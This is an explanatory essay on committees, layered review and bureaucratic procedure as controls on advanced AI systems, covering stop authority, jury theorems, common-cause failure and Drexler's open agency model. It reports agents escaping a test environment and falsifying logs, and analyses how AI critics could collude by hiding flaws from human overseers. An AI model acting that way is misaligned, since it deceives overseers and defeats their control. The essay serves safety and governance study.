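# Committees, deliberation and bureaucratic review as controls on advanced AI systems

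## What these checks are and what they need in order to control anything

Committees, deliberation and bureaucratic review are organisational procedures that set who must examine a decision, in what order, and with what power to refuse it. Hospitals, banks and courts rely on them where one person's mistake could do serious harm. People working on AI governance still debate whether these procedures can also restrain advanced AI systems and the companies that build them. The question is hard to discuss because people use the same few words, such as "oversight", "control" and "review", for arrangements that differ a good deal in what they can do.

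A committee is a group of people who decide or advise as one body, usually by vote, such as a residents' board deciding whether to replace the roof of a block of flats. A committee, board or panel is a review body if it must examine a decision or action before or after somebody takes it. Details of the voting rules can matter a lot. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a majority on a board of ten is six votes if the rule counts all members, but only four if it counts those present and seven attend. They also warn that too high a threshold biases a board towards inaction. A deadlocked board blocks a project that needs its approval, but lets through one that goes ahead unless the board objects.

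Deliberation is the exchange of reasons and information among reviewers before they decide, as when jurors discuss a case before voting. A committee can decide without deliberating, for example by voting by email with no discussion.

Layered review is a sequence of checks, each meant to catch what the one before it missed. For example, a doctor writes a prescription, a pharmacist compares it with the patient's other medicines, and a nurse reads the label at the bedside. AI developers call this defence-in-depth, and the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. If the doctor, pharmacist and nurse all read the patient's weight from the same wrong record, one error defeats all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

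Finally, bureaucratic procedure means making decisions by fixed rules, written records and assigned offices. A passport clerk refuses an incomplete application no matter who the applicant is, which makes the clerk hard to charm. But fixed rules are also easy to follow without thinking, and when that happens the procedure becomes rubber-stamping, or approval without the scrutiny it was meant to provide.

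### Where a review body can step in

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data to make predictions, classify data or generate content, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model from the system around it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter.

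A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. An evaluation systematically assesses, before or after a model or system goes into use, what it can do and what harm could follow. A release gives people outside the developer access to the model, by download or through an online service.

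A review body can intervene at each of these points, but with different evidence. Before a training run, it can withhold the computing budget, but its members have to rely on forecasts because there is no model to examine yet. After the evaluations, they have much better evidence, but the company has already spent that budget. Schuett and colleagues count the decision to release among the most important points of intervention, but it comes late. Developers also deploy systems internally for their own work, and a committee that convenes only for releases does not review that step. After a release, a developer can withdraw an online service but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

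The checks differ just as much in what they act on. Some act on the people who build and release a system. In that case the committee deals with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and may have days or weeks for each of a fairly small number of questions. Other checks act on single actions that an AI agent proposes, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending an email. There can be thousands of these a day, so people either approve whole classes of action in advance or click through requests one at a time.

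In a third arrangement, one AI model or a panel of models reviews what another proposes. AI reviewers can keep pace with an agent, but they may share its blind spots. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that "One model checking one model is one witness," citing the old legal rule that a single witness proves nothing.

Evidence about one of these situations does not automatically apply to the others. A study of juries is more relevant to people who spend several weeks deciding whether to approve a release than to an engineer who approves hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

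### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide checks into control and oversight, according to when they work and at what level. Control, such as a spending cap in the software, aims to prevent failures before or during a system's operation, through technical limits or through the people who run it. Oversight, such as an audit of last quarter's spending, mostly comes afterwards, to find and repair failures or to deter the next one, though the term also covers policy and governance at any time.

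Manheim and Homewood class a committee's review before a release as preventive oversight. The review happens early, but it is a governance function, and it prevents something only if a control carries out the decision. If the members vote no, for example, the model stays inside the company because somebody withholds access to it. Manheim and Homewood say such review needs technical expertise, precise definitions of the risks, time before deployment and managers who support it. It goes wrong when reviewers fail to foresee a failure, when they concentrate on the failures that are easy to test, or when they have to keep starting over because the models keep improving.

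The distinction between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary, as Manheim and Homewood concede. A human inspector at the end of an automated factory line is a control if she is counted as part of the line and exercises oversight if she is not, but the same faulty products reach the customer either way. The practical questions are whether anything can stop a wrong decision from causing harm and whether someone can detect the failure at all. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failure as the basic requirement of every kind of oversight.

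*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. This excludes limits that designers set before the system exists, which Manheim and Homewood would include.

### Five tests

Rosenbacke and colleagues define institutional control by what specific people and institutions can do in practice. They must be able to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action before it is too late to make a difference. Those people and institutions must also answer for failing to act when they should. Being able to warn, audit or recommend is not enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this from technical control, which is the practical ability to monitor, constrain or stop the machine. Institutional control depends on technical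 control, but the ability to stop a machine is of little use if nobody has the authority to do it.

Manheim and Homewood disagree somewhat with this view, since they hold that a governance body never exercises control itself. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because both views require people to make a decision and a mechanism to make it effective.

Five tests for any review body follow from the parts of the definition. To detect a problem, people need information. To challenge a decision and survive the challenge, they need independence. To stop something they need authority, and also a machine that stops. All of it must happen while stopping still matters, which takes time. Put as questions:

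- Information: do the reviewers see and understand enough to notice a serious problem, from sources other than the people or the system under review?
- Authority: does their refusal bind, or may management treat it as advice? The power to halt a training run, a release or a running system is called stop authority.
- Independence: can they refuse without putting their pay or position in the hands of those whose plan they refuse?
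- Time: can they understand the problem and act before the harm is past undoing?
- A technical means of stopping: when they decide to stop the system, does it stop?

Accountability is part of the definition but needs no separate test. It gives people a reason to use the power they have, but someone who lacked the information, authority or time to prevent a disaster can still be held accountable for it afterwards.

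Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) independently reached nearly the same conclusion in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which asked when a single person who supervises an AI system reduces risk. They concluded that the person must have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up these four conditions as design requirements for such jobs.

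For a committee, causal power covers both authority and the technical means of stopping a system, and epistemic access means having information. Intentions are harder to assess because nobody can inspect a committee member's motives, so an institution looks instead at who pays her and who can dismiss her. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. A committee with forty routine approvals on its agenda has the same problem.

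The tests are conditions derived from an argument, and no experiment shows that organisations which meet them have fewer accidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this. They collect fifty older mechanisms, from the jury to the stock-exchange circuit breaker, and call them illustrations rather than evidence of what will work for AI. Three of them also disclose that they work on tools for decision review. A body that passes all five tests can still judge badly, but the tests are useful because a body that fails any of them cannot reliably stop anything, even if its charter gives it that power.

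In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write the gap between capability and control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. They acknowledge that neither term has an agreed measure, so for now the formula is shorthand and can't replace the five questions with a measurement.

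### A committee and a payment system

A hypothetical wholesaler wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent would read invoices, match them with orders and send about 300 payments each working day, none above €20,000. A committee of five, which meets every Tuesday, must approve the agent's access to the payment system. The chair is the head of finance, who proposed the agent and whose bonus depends on the savings. The members have a two-page summary from the software's vendor, who reports that the agent handled 99.5 per cent of test invoices correctly. They discuss the proposal for ten minutes and approve it.

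The members have little information. An error rate of 0.5 per cent means one or two wrong payments a day, or seven to eight between one Tuesday and the next, and the summary does not show whether a typical error is a few cents or a full payment to a fraudster. The members would need the failed test cases and a list of the accounts the agent can access. They would also need someone able to understand both; the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) notes that an ethics committee may lack the expertise for a particular case. Once the agent is running, a separate system must keep the log. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on this because, in the 2026 incidents, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and falsified their own activity logs.

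If the committee's rules cover only the granting of access, and the head of finance must sign any withdrawal, the committee can approve the agent but has no authority to stop it. Even a refusal might achieve nothing if any purchasing clerk can connect the agent with her own password. The formal procedure would then exist without affecting what the company does, which organisation theorists call decoupling.

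The review is not independent, because the chair benefits if the committee approves the agent. The agent's payments also lack an independent check, which is easier to miss. Banks and accounts departments have long followed the rule that whoever enters a payment cannot approve it. An agent that both prepares and sends payments breaks that rule every minute or two, however carefully the committee reviewed the agent beforehand.

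The committee meets on Tuesdays, so a fault that begins on a Tuesday afternoon could affect about 1,500 payments over five working days before the next meeting. At the limit of €20,000 each, those payments would total €30 million. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board unable to call ad hoc meetings cannot respond adequately to emergencies. Here even an emergency meeting would be slow, because the agent can send payments faster than five people can review the problem. The wholesaler needs a daily payment cap in the software and a named duty officer who may suspend the agent at once and explain the decision to the committee later. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the cap and the officer are control and the Tuesday vote is oversight.

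Suspending the agent may not stop it. The officer can cancel the agent's password, but payments already in the bank's queue may still go out, and a second copy of the agent may hold a second password. Sterz and colleagues class a broken stop button as a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to make a difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. The wholesaler can test its own by cutting the agent's access on a quiet day and watching what happens.

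Finding a wrong payment late still helps, because banks can sometimes reverse it. When no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If the log covers 90 per cent of the wrong payments, reviewers notice 60 per cent of those, and the bank recovers half of what they notice, the company undoes about 27 of every hundred wrong payments (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27). A longer discussion on Tuesday would improve that result only if it led to a better log, more attentive reviewers or quicker calls to the bank.

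The approval also goes out of date if the system changes, for example if the purchasing department later lets the agent change suppliers' bank details. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. If the wholesaler's committee forgot about its agent, the agent would stop paying suppliers, and their complaints would alert the committee.

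## What theory predicts about panels and layers of review

### Weber on bureaucracy

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote the best-known explanation of how an organisation gets thousands of people to act predictably. His *Bureaucracy* (1921) lists six features of modern administration. Each office has fixed duties and a limited right to give orders. Higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials keep written files, have specialist training, work full time, and decide by general rules that they can learn. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) calls this an ideal type, meaning a model for comparing real organisations. It does not measure how well any real office controlled its staff.

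The features control officials by limiting what each can do alone. A tax inspector can open cases only in her own district, her superior can read the file afterwards, and her salary, promotion and pension all come from the office. She has few chances to favour a friend and a good deal to lose if she tries. In the longer extract of his text in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber describes the official as a small cog who normally cannot start or stop the mechanism, because only those at the very top can.

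Bureaucracy is a limited safeguard against the people who run it. Rules that prevent an engineer from skipping a safety test do not prevent the chief executive from abolishing the test. Weber observed that a well-ordered administration works for anybody who gains control of it, so an occupying army needs to replace only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on without him. Some people have proposed organising AI systems on Weber's plan, and those systems would also work for whoever gained control of them.

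Weber wrote that committees cause friction and delay, have to compromise between opposing views, and depend less on their superiors than a single official does, all of which makes administration slower and less precise. For a review body, however, depending less on superiors is an advantage. Weber also noted that the German state could remove an officer or administrator far more easily than a judge. People with stop authority need protection from removal closer to a judge's, or they will be as easy to replace as any other official.

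### Condorcet's jury theorem

A committee that nobody can dismiss may still judge badly. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a group judges better than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls his result the first and simplest of a family of theorems on this question.

Suppose a group with an odd number of members, n, chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so that learning that one member is wrong tells you nothing about the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

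P = Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), added up over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. If p is above one half, P rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

If five reviewers judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With fifteen such reviewers, the figure rises to 95 per cent. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of fifteen only 21 per cent. Reviewers can easily do worse than a coin toss on a particular case, for instance when the developer's tests leave out the one task on which the model is dangerous. In that case a larger committee is more likely than a smaller one to reach the wrong answer.

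The assumption that panel members make independent errors is a bigger problem. Five professors with secure jobs elsewhere are independent of management, which was one of the five tests above, but they will tend to make the same mistakes if they all read the same evaluation report. A panel of AI models can have this problem too, since different models often err on the same questions.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two assumptions are in fundamental tension. The evaluation report shows why. Across all the reports they read, the professors may each be right 70 per cent of the time, but their errors are not independent, because a good report makes them right together and a bad one makes them wrong together. If we consider only the cases in which they read one particular misleading report, their remaining individual errors might be independent, but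 each professor is now more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich (2008) examined several ways of defining the probabilities and found none that justifies both assumptions at once.

The 84 per cent is therefore better treated as an upper limit for reviewers of that quality who each vote once. If a report is right 70 per cent of the time, and all five reviewers follow it in half of all cases and err independently in the other half, the majority is right about 77 per cent of the time. The panel still does better than one reviewer, but by only half as much as it would if all errors were independent.

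### How many objections should block a proposal

The theorem treats all errors alike, but a review body can err either by approving something hazardous or by refusing something safe. Suppose each of five reviewers objects to a real hazard with probability 0.7 and to a safe proposal with probability 0.1, again independently. How often the panel makes each mistake depends heavily on how many objections are needed to block a proposal.

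| Objections needed to block | Hazards caught | Safe proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single veto) | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 | 97% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.05% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 17% | 0.001% |

Suppose any one of five members can veto a proposal, and each independently misses 30 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe proposals. A hazard gets past the committee only if all five miss it, which happens with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. A safe proposal is approved only if none of the five raises a false alarm, which happens with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the committee rejects about 41 per cent of safe proposals.

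Which rule is best depends on how common hazards are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose five of every 100 proposals are hazardous. A majority rule lets through about 0.8 of those five and refuses 0.8 of the 95 safe ones. Requiring two objections lets through 0.15 hazards and refuses about 8 safe proposals. The veto lets through almost no hazards but refuses 39 safe proposals. Moving from a majority to two objections is worthwhile if an accident does more than about ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing a proposal, and moving from two objections to a veto is worthwhile only if it does more than about 220 times as much. An irreversible catastrophe may exceed that ratio, in which case the veto is the right rule, but a veto would be far too strict when the risk is that an AI agent sends a duplicate invoice.

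The veto also has a practical weakness, because nearly nine in ten refusals under it are false alarms. Once managers notice, they may look for ways around the committee, or members may stop objecting unless they are certain, in which case the 0.7 in the calculation is no longer accurate.

Correlated errors also weaken a veto rule more than majority rule. If the five members follow one shared report in half of all cases, as before, a panel with a veto rule misses about one hazard in seven instead of one in 400. Adding another member with a veto helps only if she might notice a hazard the others missed.

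### Layers of review

In layered review, each layer can veto a proposal that the others would approve. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of hazards, independently of one another, only 0.1 per cent of hazards (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But false alarms accumulate. If each layer wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe proposals, again independently, the three together stop about 27 per cent.

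Engineers have used this multiplication since the 1950s, when John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why aviation regulators came to depend on it. No laboratory can run an aircraft part long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours. But if tests show that a part fails with probability 0.0001, two such parts that fail independently will both fail with probability 0.00000001, and the manufacturer can claim to have demonstrated a reliability that nobody could have tested directly.

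But parts are seldom independent. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. The industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The Ariane 5 rocket veered off course in 1996 after its guidance computer and an identical backup failed because of the same error. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and left the same seals out of each. Organisations make mistakes of this kind too. In 2007 a bomber left the US air base at Minot carrying nuclear missiles after several successive checks had failed.

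*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a paper by a NASA engineer, estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. If that share applies to the three layers, then of the 10 per cent of hazards that each layer misses, one percentage point has a cause that defeats every layer, and the other nine points are independent. The total that gets through is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 per cent, which is more than ten times the original estimate.

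Further layers hardly help. Two layers would let through 1.8 per cent, three 1.1 per cent and four 1.0 per cent, and no number of layers can bring the figure below 1 per cent. Halving the share of failures that have common causes would cut the figure for three layers to about 0.6 per cent. Jones's estimate of a tenth for this share comes from engineering. The share could well be higher for committees, because people in one company read the same documents, talk to each other and work for the same boss.

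Jones recommends different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared power or control. Airlines apply the idea to people. Before a twin-engined aircraft may fly far out over an ocean, the airline must have different staff do the same maintenance job on each engine. A frontier developer could likewise have two teams design their own tests instead of asking the second team to read the first team's results. This helps, but teams with similar training tend to overlook similar things, and experiments that Downer cites found that different designs still fail together more often than fully independent ones would.

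This matters for a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that multiplies the miss rates of its safeguards is claiming that they fail independently, whether or not it has tested that claim. According to Downer, aviation can safely use such calculations because regulators in practice rely on long experience with earlier, similar aircraft. Regulators of a new and fast-changing technology have little besides the calculations to rely on.

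### Sagan's three reasons why more checking can be worse

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that extra checks can do harm, whereas in the cases discussed so far an extra reviewer was at worst useless. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he examined proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and warned that they could increase the danger. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument.

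His first reason is that a new component can introduce a new common-cause failure. Downer gives a simple example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four, because the extra engines make it less likely that all of them stop but add more engines that might explode. In a guard force, the equivalent is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. In AI review, it might be a reviewer with access to the model's files who leaks them or loses the laptop holding them.

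The second reason is diffusion of responsibility, which Sagan calls "social shirking". Unlike mechanical backups, people know about each other, and they relax when they believe somebody else will catch the mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the large number of reviewers was part of the cause, but this is a guess, since nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found the error.

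Shirking does more harm the faster people relax as others are added. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then stop 84 per cent of attacks, four stop 76 per cent, and six stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each new guard. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, five guards stop about 92 per cent of attacks, and the rate declines only slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5 per cent, the rate gets close to 100 per cent and stays there.

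Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right. He thought the collapse to zero implausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently find them useful. He also argued that extra people might help each other, since a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task, and one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. But he added problems that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that expands its force in a hurry may end up with tired guards, shorter training and weaker background checks. He proposed settling the matter with exercises in which mock attackers try to get in. A review body can do something similar by occasionally putting a proposal with a known flaw on its agenda and counting who notices.

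Sagan's third reason is that people who feel protected take more risks, which he calls overcompensation. His example is the safety cap on aspirin bottles, which led to more child poisonings because parents began to leave the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. A development team may likewise test less carefully because a committee will look at the model later. Whether this cancels the benefit of review depends on what share of hazardous proposals the committee catches. If it catches 84 per cent, the team would have to submit about six times as many hazardous proposals before the public was worse off than with no committee. If it catches only 20 per cent, an increase of a quarter is enough.

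*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a generic security system. Common-cause errors made adding guards backfire, and shirking made the effect worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause it. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so this result supports Sagan's logic more than it shows that real organisations behave this way.

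### The principal-agent problem

Shirking is one example of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal is someone who gets an agent (here a person or organisation, not an AI agent) to act for her. The agent usually knows more than she does and wants somewhat different things. She cannot fully observe what he knows or how hard he works, so he can put his own interests ahead of hers. A shareholder has this problem with a chief executive, and a review body has it with the team whose model it reviews.

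Long before economists developed a similar theory, Weber wrote, in the text in *Theoretical Genealogies*, that the political master always stands before the trained official as a "dilettante facing the expert", even when the master is a parliament or a people with the right to dismiss officials. He adds that bureaucracies increase the official's advantage by keeping what they know secret. A committee that learns about a model only from its developers may therefore approve whatever they want, even if it has full formal authority.

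The usual remedies are to observe the agent more closely and to change what he gains or loses. Closer observation also reduces the penalty needed to deter him. Suppose a team would gain €50,000 in bonuses by hiding a failed test, and an audit would discover this one time in ten. If the team keeps the bonus either way and cares only about the average outcome, the penalty must exceed €500,000 to deter hiding the test, which is more than a company can usually take from its employees. If audits discover half of all hidden results, a penalty of just over €100,000 is enough. A review body that can inspect the original test records can therefore rely on much smaller penalties than one that reads summaries.

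Incentives can also distort the work they are supposed to improve. People who earn more for results that are easy to measure will neglect results that are harder to measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A developer that pays managers for releasing models on schedule, but has no comparable measure of accidents avoided, should expect them to pay more attention to the schedule than to preventing accidents.

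Reviewers are agents too, and they need an incentive to review carefully. A reviewer who refuses a dangerous release may never be able to prove that it was dangerous, while everyone can see what was lost through the delay. If she approves it and it goes wrong, she can share the blame with the rest of the panel. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. They also want the record to show what evidence and warnings that person had, so that a reasonable decision that turns out badly does not ruin her.

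### Decoupling

Principal-agent theory assumes that the principal wants the review to work, but an organisation may have other reasons to set one up. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because investors, regulators and the public expect to see them. An ethics committee makes a company look responsible rather than careless, whether or not such committees do any good.

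Following the formal structure exactly may interfere with daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations deal with this conflict by decoupling the two: they keep the structure for outsiders to see, do the work by other means, and avoid looking too closely at whether the structure affects the work. This can happen without anyone lying, as when a committee's sincere and hard-working members meet only after the company has settled the launch date.

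Staff can produce the same result by working around the rules. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat safety rules, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket, because the rules stop them from getting the job done. An engineer who has to request approval for each action of an AI agent might similarly give the agent general permission at the start of the week to get the work done.

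Decoupling is hard for outsiders to detect because the minutes, charter and membership list look like those of a working committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. They also warn that a company may log objections only after the decision, so the record shows dissent that could not have affected it.

The majority committee in the example above would refuse about five proposals in a hundred. If a real committee has approved a hundred in a row, it may be rubber-stamping them, or teams may be withdrawing their worst proposals because they expect a refusal. Evaluators can distinguish the two by checking whether anyone changed earlier drafts with the committee in mind.

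### Conditions for a review body to add safety

A review body can add safety only if its members object to hazardous proposals more often than to safe ones. A reviewer who objects to 30 per cent of each adds only delay, and twenty such reviewers would be no more informative than one. The members' errors must also be partly independent, which requires different evidence and tests as well as different people. The number of objections needed to block a proposal must depend on the potential harm, and where that harm would be enormous and permanent, one or very few should be enough.

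Reviewers need reasons to act on what they find. Each should have some part of the work that she knows nobody else will check, and should lose nothing by refusing approval. Developers must not respond to the review by taking on more risk than it removes, so somebody has to track what they submit as well as what the committee approves.

Finally, the committee's refusal has to change what the organisation does and bind its leaders as well as its engineers. If the chief executive can dissolve the committee as soon as it refuses, its role is only advisory.

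## Arguments over committees that face systems more capable than their members

Reviewers may lose the ability to tell hazardous proposals from safe ones when the proposals come from an AI system that is much better than they are at the work under review. Nobody has yet had to review a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, so the debate over whether committees could do it relies heavily on argument. Some steps in the debate follow deductively from their assumptions, so no experiment could overturn them, while others could be supported or undermined by observations of AI systems.

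### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his books on nanotechnology, argues that organisational structure can make very capable AI systems safe to use. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he criticised the habit of treating advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. He later called his alternative the open agency model, using "agency" to mean an organisation. An open agency divides planning and execution among separate systems and people, who have to pass the plan to one another in writing. A single AI agent may instead form its plans internally, where nobody can read them, and then carry them out itself.

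Suppose a health ministry has four years and €200 million to build a factory that can make 50 million doses of vaccine a year. It asks several AI models to write competing plans. A model produces a different plan each time someone prompts it, so the ministry can ask for twenty plans and throw away nineteen.

Other models then criticise the plans. One criticism might be that the cheapest plan depends on a single supplier of sterile filters, and another that the cooling system would fail in a heatwave. A human board reads the plans and criticisms and chooses a plan. Drexler's first description of this approach left open who chooses, but *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement, gives the choice to people with competing AI advisers.

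Once the board has chosen a plan, AI agents with narrow tasks carry it out. One agent may order up to €2 million of steel before the end of March, but may not sign any other contract. Separate systems compare deliveries and invoices with the plan and report to the board, which can change the plan at any stage.

Drexler thinks this arrangement makes several familiar dangers easier to handle. If the ministry decides it needs 80 million doses, it writes a new brief, whereas a single agent pursuing the old goal might resist the change. The agents that do the work have budgets and deadlines, which leave little room for open-ended pursuit of power. He sees nothing wrong with using a single agent to play chess or drive a car. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues more generally that organisations get people to do a task through authority, delegation, accountability and review, without controlling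 what they think or hope for.

If the agents can do only what the board has approved, and the board never approves a hazardous plan, it follows that no hazardous plan goes ahead. It is an empirical question whether the limits hold in practice, whether the board can recognise a hazardous plan, and whether anyone will build AI systems this way. Drexler described language models as systems that produce text on request and do not seek goals, and he doubted that agents built from them were a good starting point for safety. Developers have since trained language models to pursue long tasks as agents, so a company that wants an open agency now has to build it largely from the kind of agents he had doubts about.

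Several of the benefits do not depend on dividing the work, because the ministry could give a single agent the same budget and deadline and require the same board to approve its plan. Dividing the work adds safety only if separate critics notice flaws that the proposing system missed or hid. To test this, the ministry could plant flaws and compare how many each arrangement catches.

The board's choice also supplies little of the information in the plan. Choosing one plan from N supplies log₂N bits, so a choice among twenty supplies about 4.3 bits, and a choice among four billion only 32. A ten-page plan contains tens of thousands of bits, almost all from the models. A board that repeatedly chooses between two versions and asks for a revision supplies one more bit each time, and written comments supply many more. The number of bits does not measure a choice's importance, however, since a single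 bit is enough to refuse a plan.

### The Ideal Bureaucratic Structure

A related proposal, the Ideal Bureaucratic Structure, applies Weber's account of bureaucracy to AI agents. A person or an AI system could hold each office. The holder would need training and certification for its duties, and would gain wider authority only when a higher office promoted it. An AI system that licenses taxis might check applications and issue permits but have no power to change the fee. If it built up a good record, a higher office might let it hear appeals too.

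The idea is attractive as a safeguard because the organisation would keep working in much the same way whoever held each office. AI officials with fixed duties would adapt less well than agents free to improvise, but they would be easier to control. The proposal suits a world in which many AI systems gradually improve side by side, though it is much less clear how it would restrain a superintelligence.

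Critics of the proposal reply that officials learn to pursue whatever earns them promotion. If the taxi office promotes systems that process applications quickly, it may end up with systems that approve everybody. Supporters answer that many failures of human bureaucracy come from how little people can read, remember and pass on, and that AI officials would have fewer such limits. This is an empirical claim, and it answers only part of the objection, because an official who reads every file can still pursue the wrong target. The office could check for this by reviewing a random sample of permits each month.

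Another objection is that a procedure that could not have controlled Robert Moses cannot be expected to control an AI system that understands procedures better than he did. Moses was the unelected official who directed the building of many of New York's parks, bridges and expressways. He rose through the bureaucracy and learned to use its procedures for his own ends, and the results served wealthy white residents better than many others.

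Drexler's design offers a partial answer. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* recommends using fixed models that treat each problem as a separate decision, with no memory of earlier ones. Moses needed to remember favours and enemies to build up his power, and a system that carries nothing from one task to the next cannot accumulate influence through its own memory. It could still leave notes in the files for use in later tasks, though, and an agent that spends months managing a building project needs a memory to do its job. An organisation that uses such agents can watch for growing influence by recording each agent's permissions every month and asking who approved any increase.

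### Whether AI reviewers would collude

The critics and monitors Drexler proposes are AI systems too, and they might cooperate with the systems they are supposed to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, made this objection to Drexler directly. Suppose twenty systems are all much more intelligent than their overseers, and all would do better by cooperating with each other than by betraying each other. Yudkowsky thinks it arrogant to expect that people could design incentives clever enough to stop them from cooperating. The systems could predict one another's reasoning and agree to cooperate on that basis. People could not join the agreement because they would understand the systems too poorly to know which promises to believe.

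A critic system can do better by hiding a flaw in another system's plan than by reporting it, even if the two systems have different goals. Suppose the proposing system has hidden a flaw and the critic has detected it. Each system values getting its own way at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If the critic reports the flaw, people switch both systems off and each gets 0. If it keeps quiet and the two later toss a coin to decide which gets its way, each can expect 0.5. Silence would lose this advantage only if their goals were exactly opposed, so that each valued the other's success at −1. The expected value of silence would then be 0 (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1), the same as reporting.

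But the conclusion depends on the payoffs, which the system's designers can partly choose. Suppose ten other critics have also seen the flaw, and each would stay silent with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, which reduces the value of silence from 0.5 to about 0.17. The critic would then report the flaw for any reward it values more than that. Yudkowsky would dispute the assumption of independence, since systems that can predict each other might all stay silent together.

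Drexler's reply is that designers can make collusion difficult, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists the conditions that matter.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses | The others can succeed without it | The attempt fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only through a few limited channels |
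| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Single, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge | All know the situation they share | They lack this shared knowledge |

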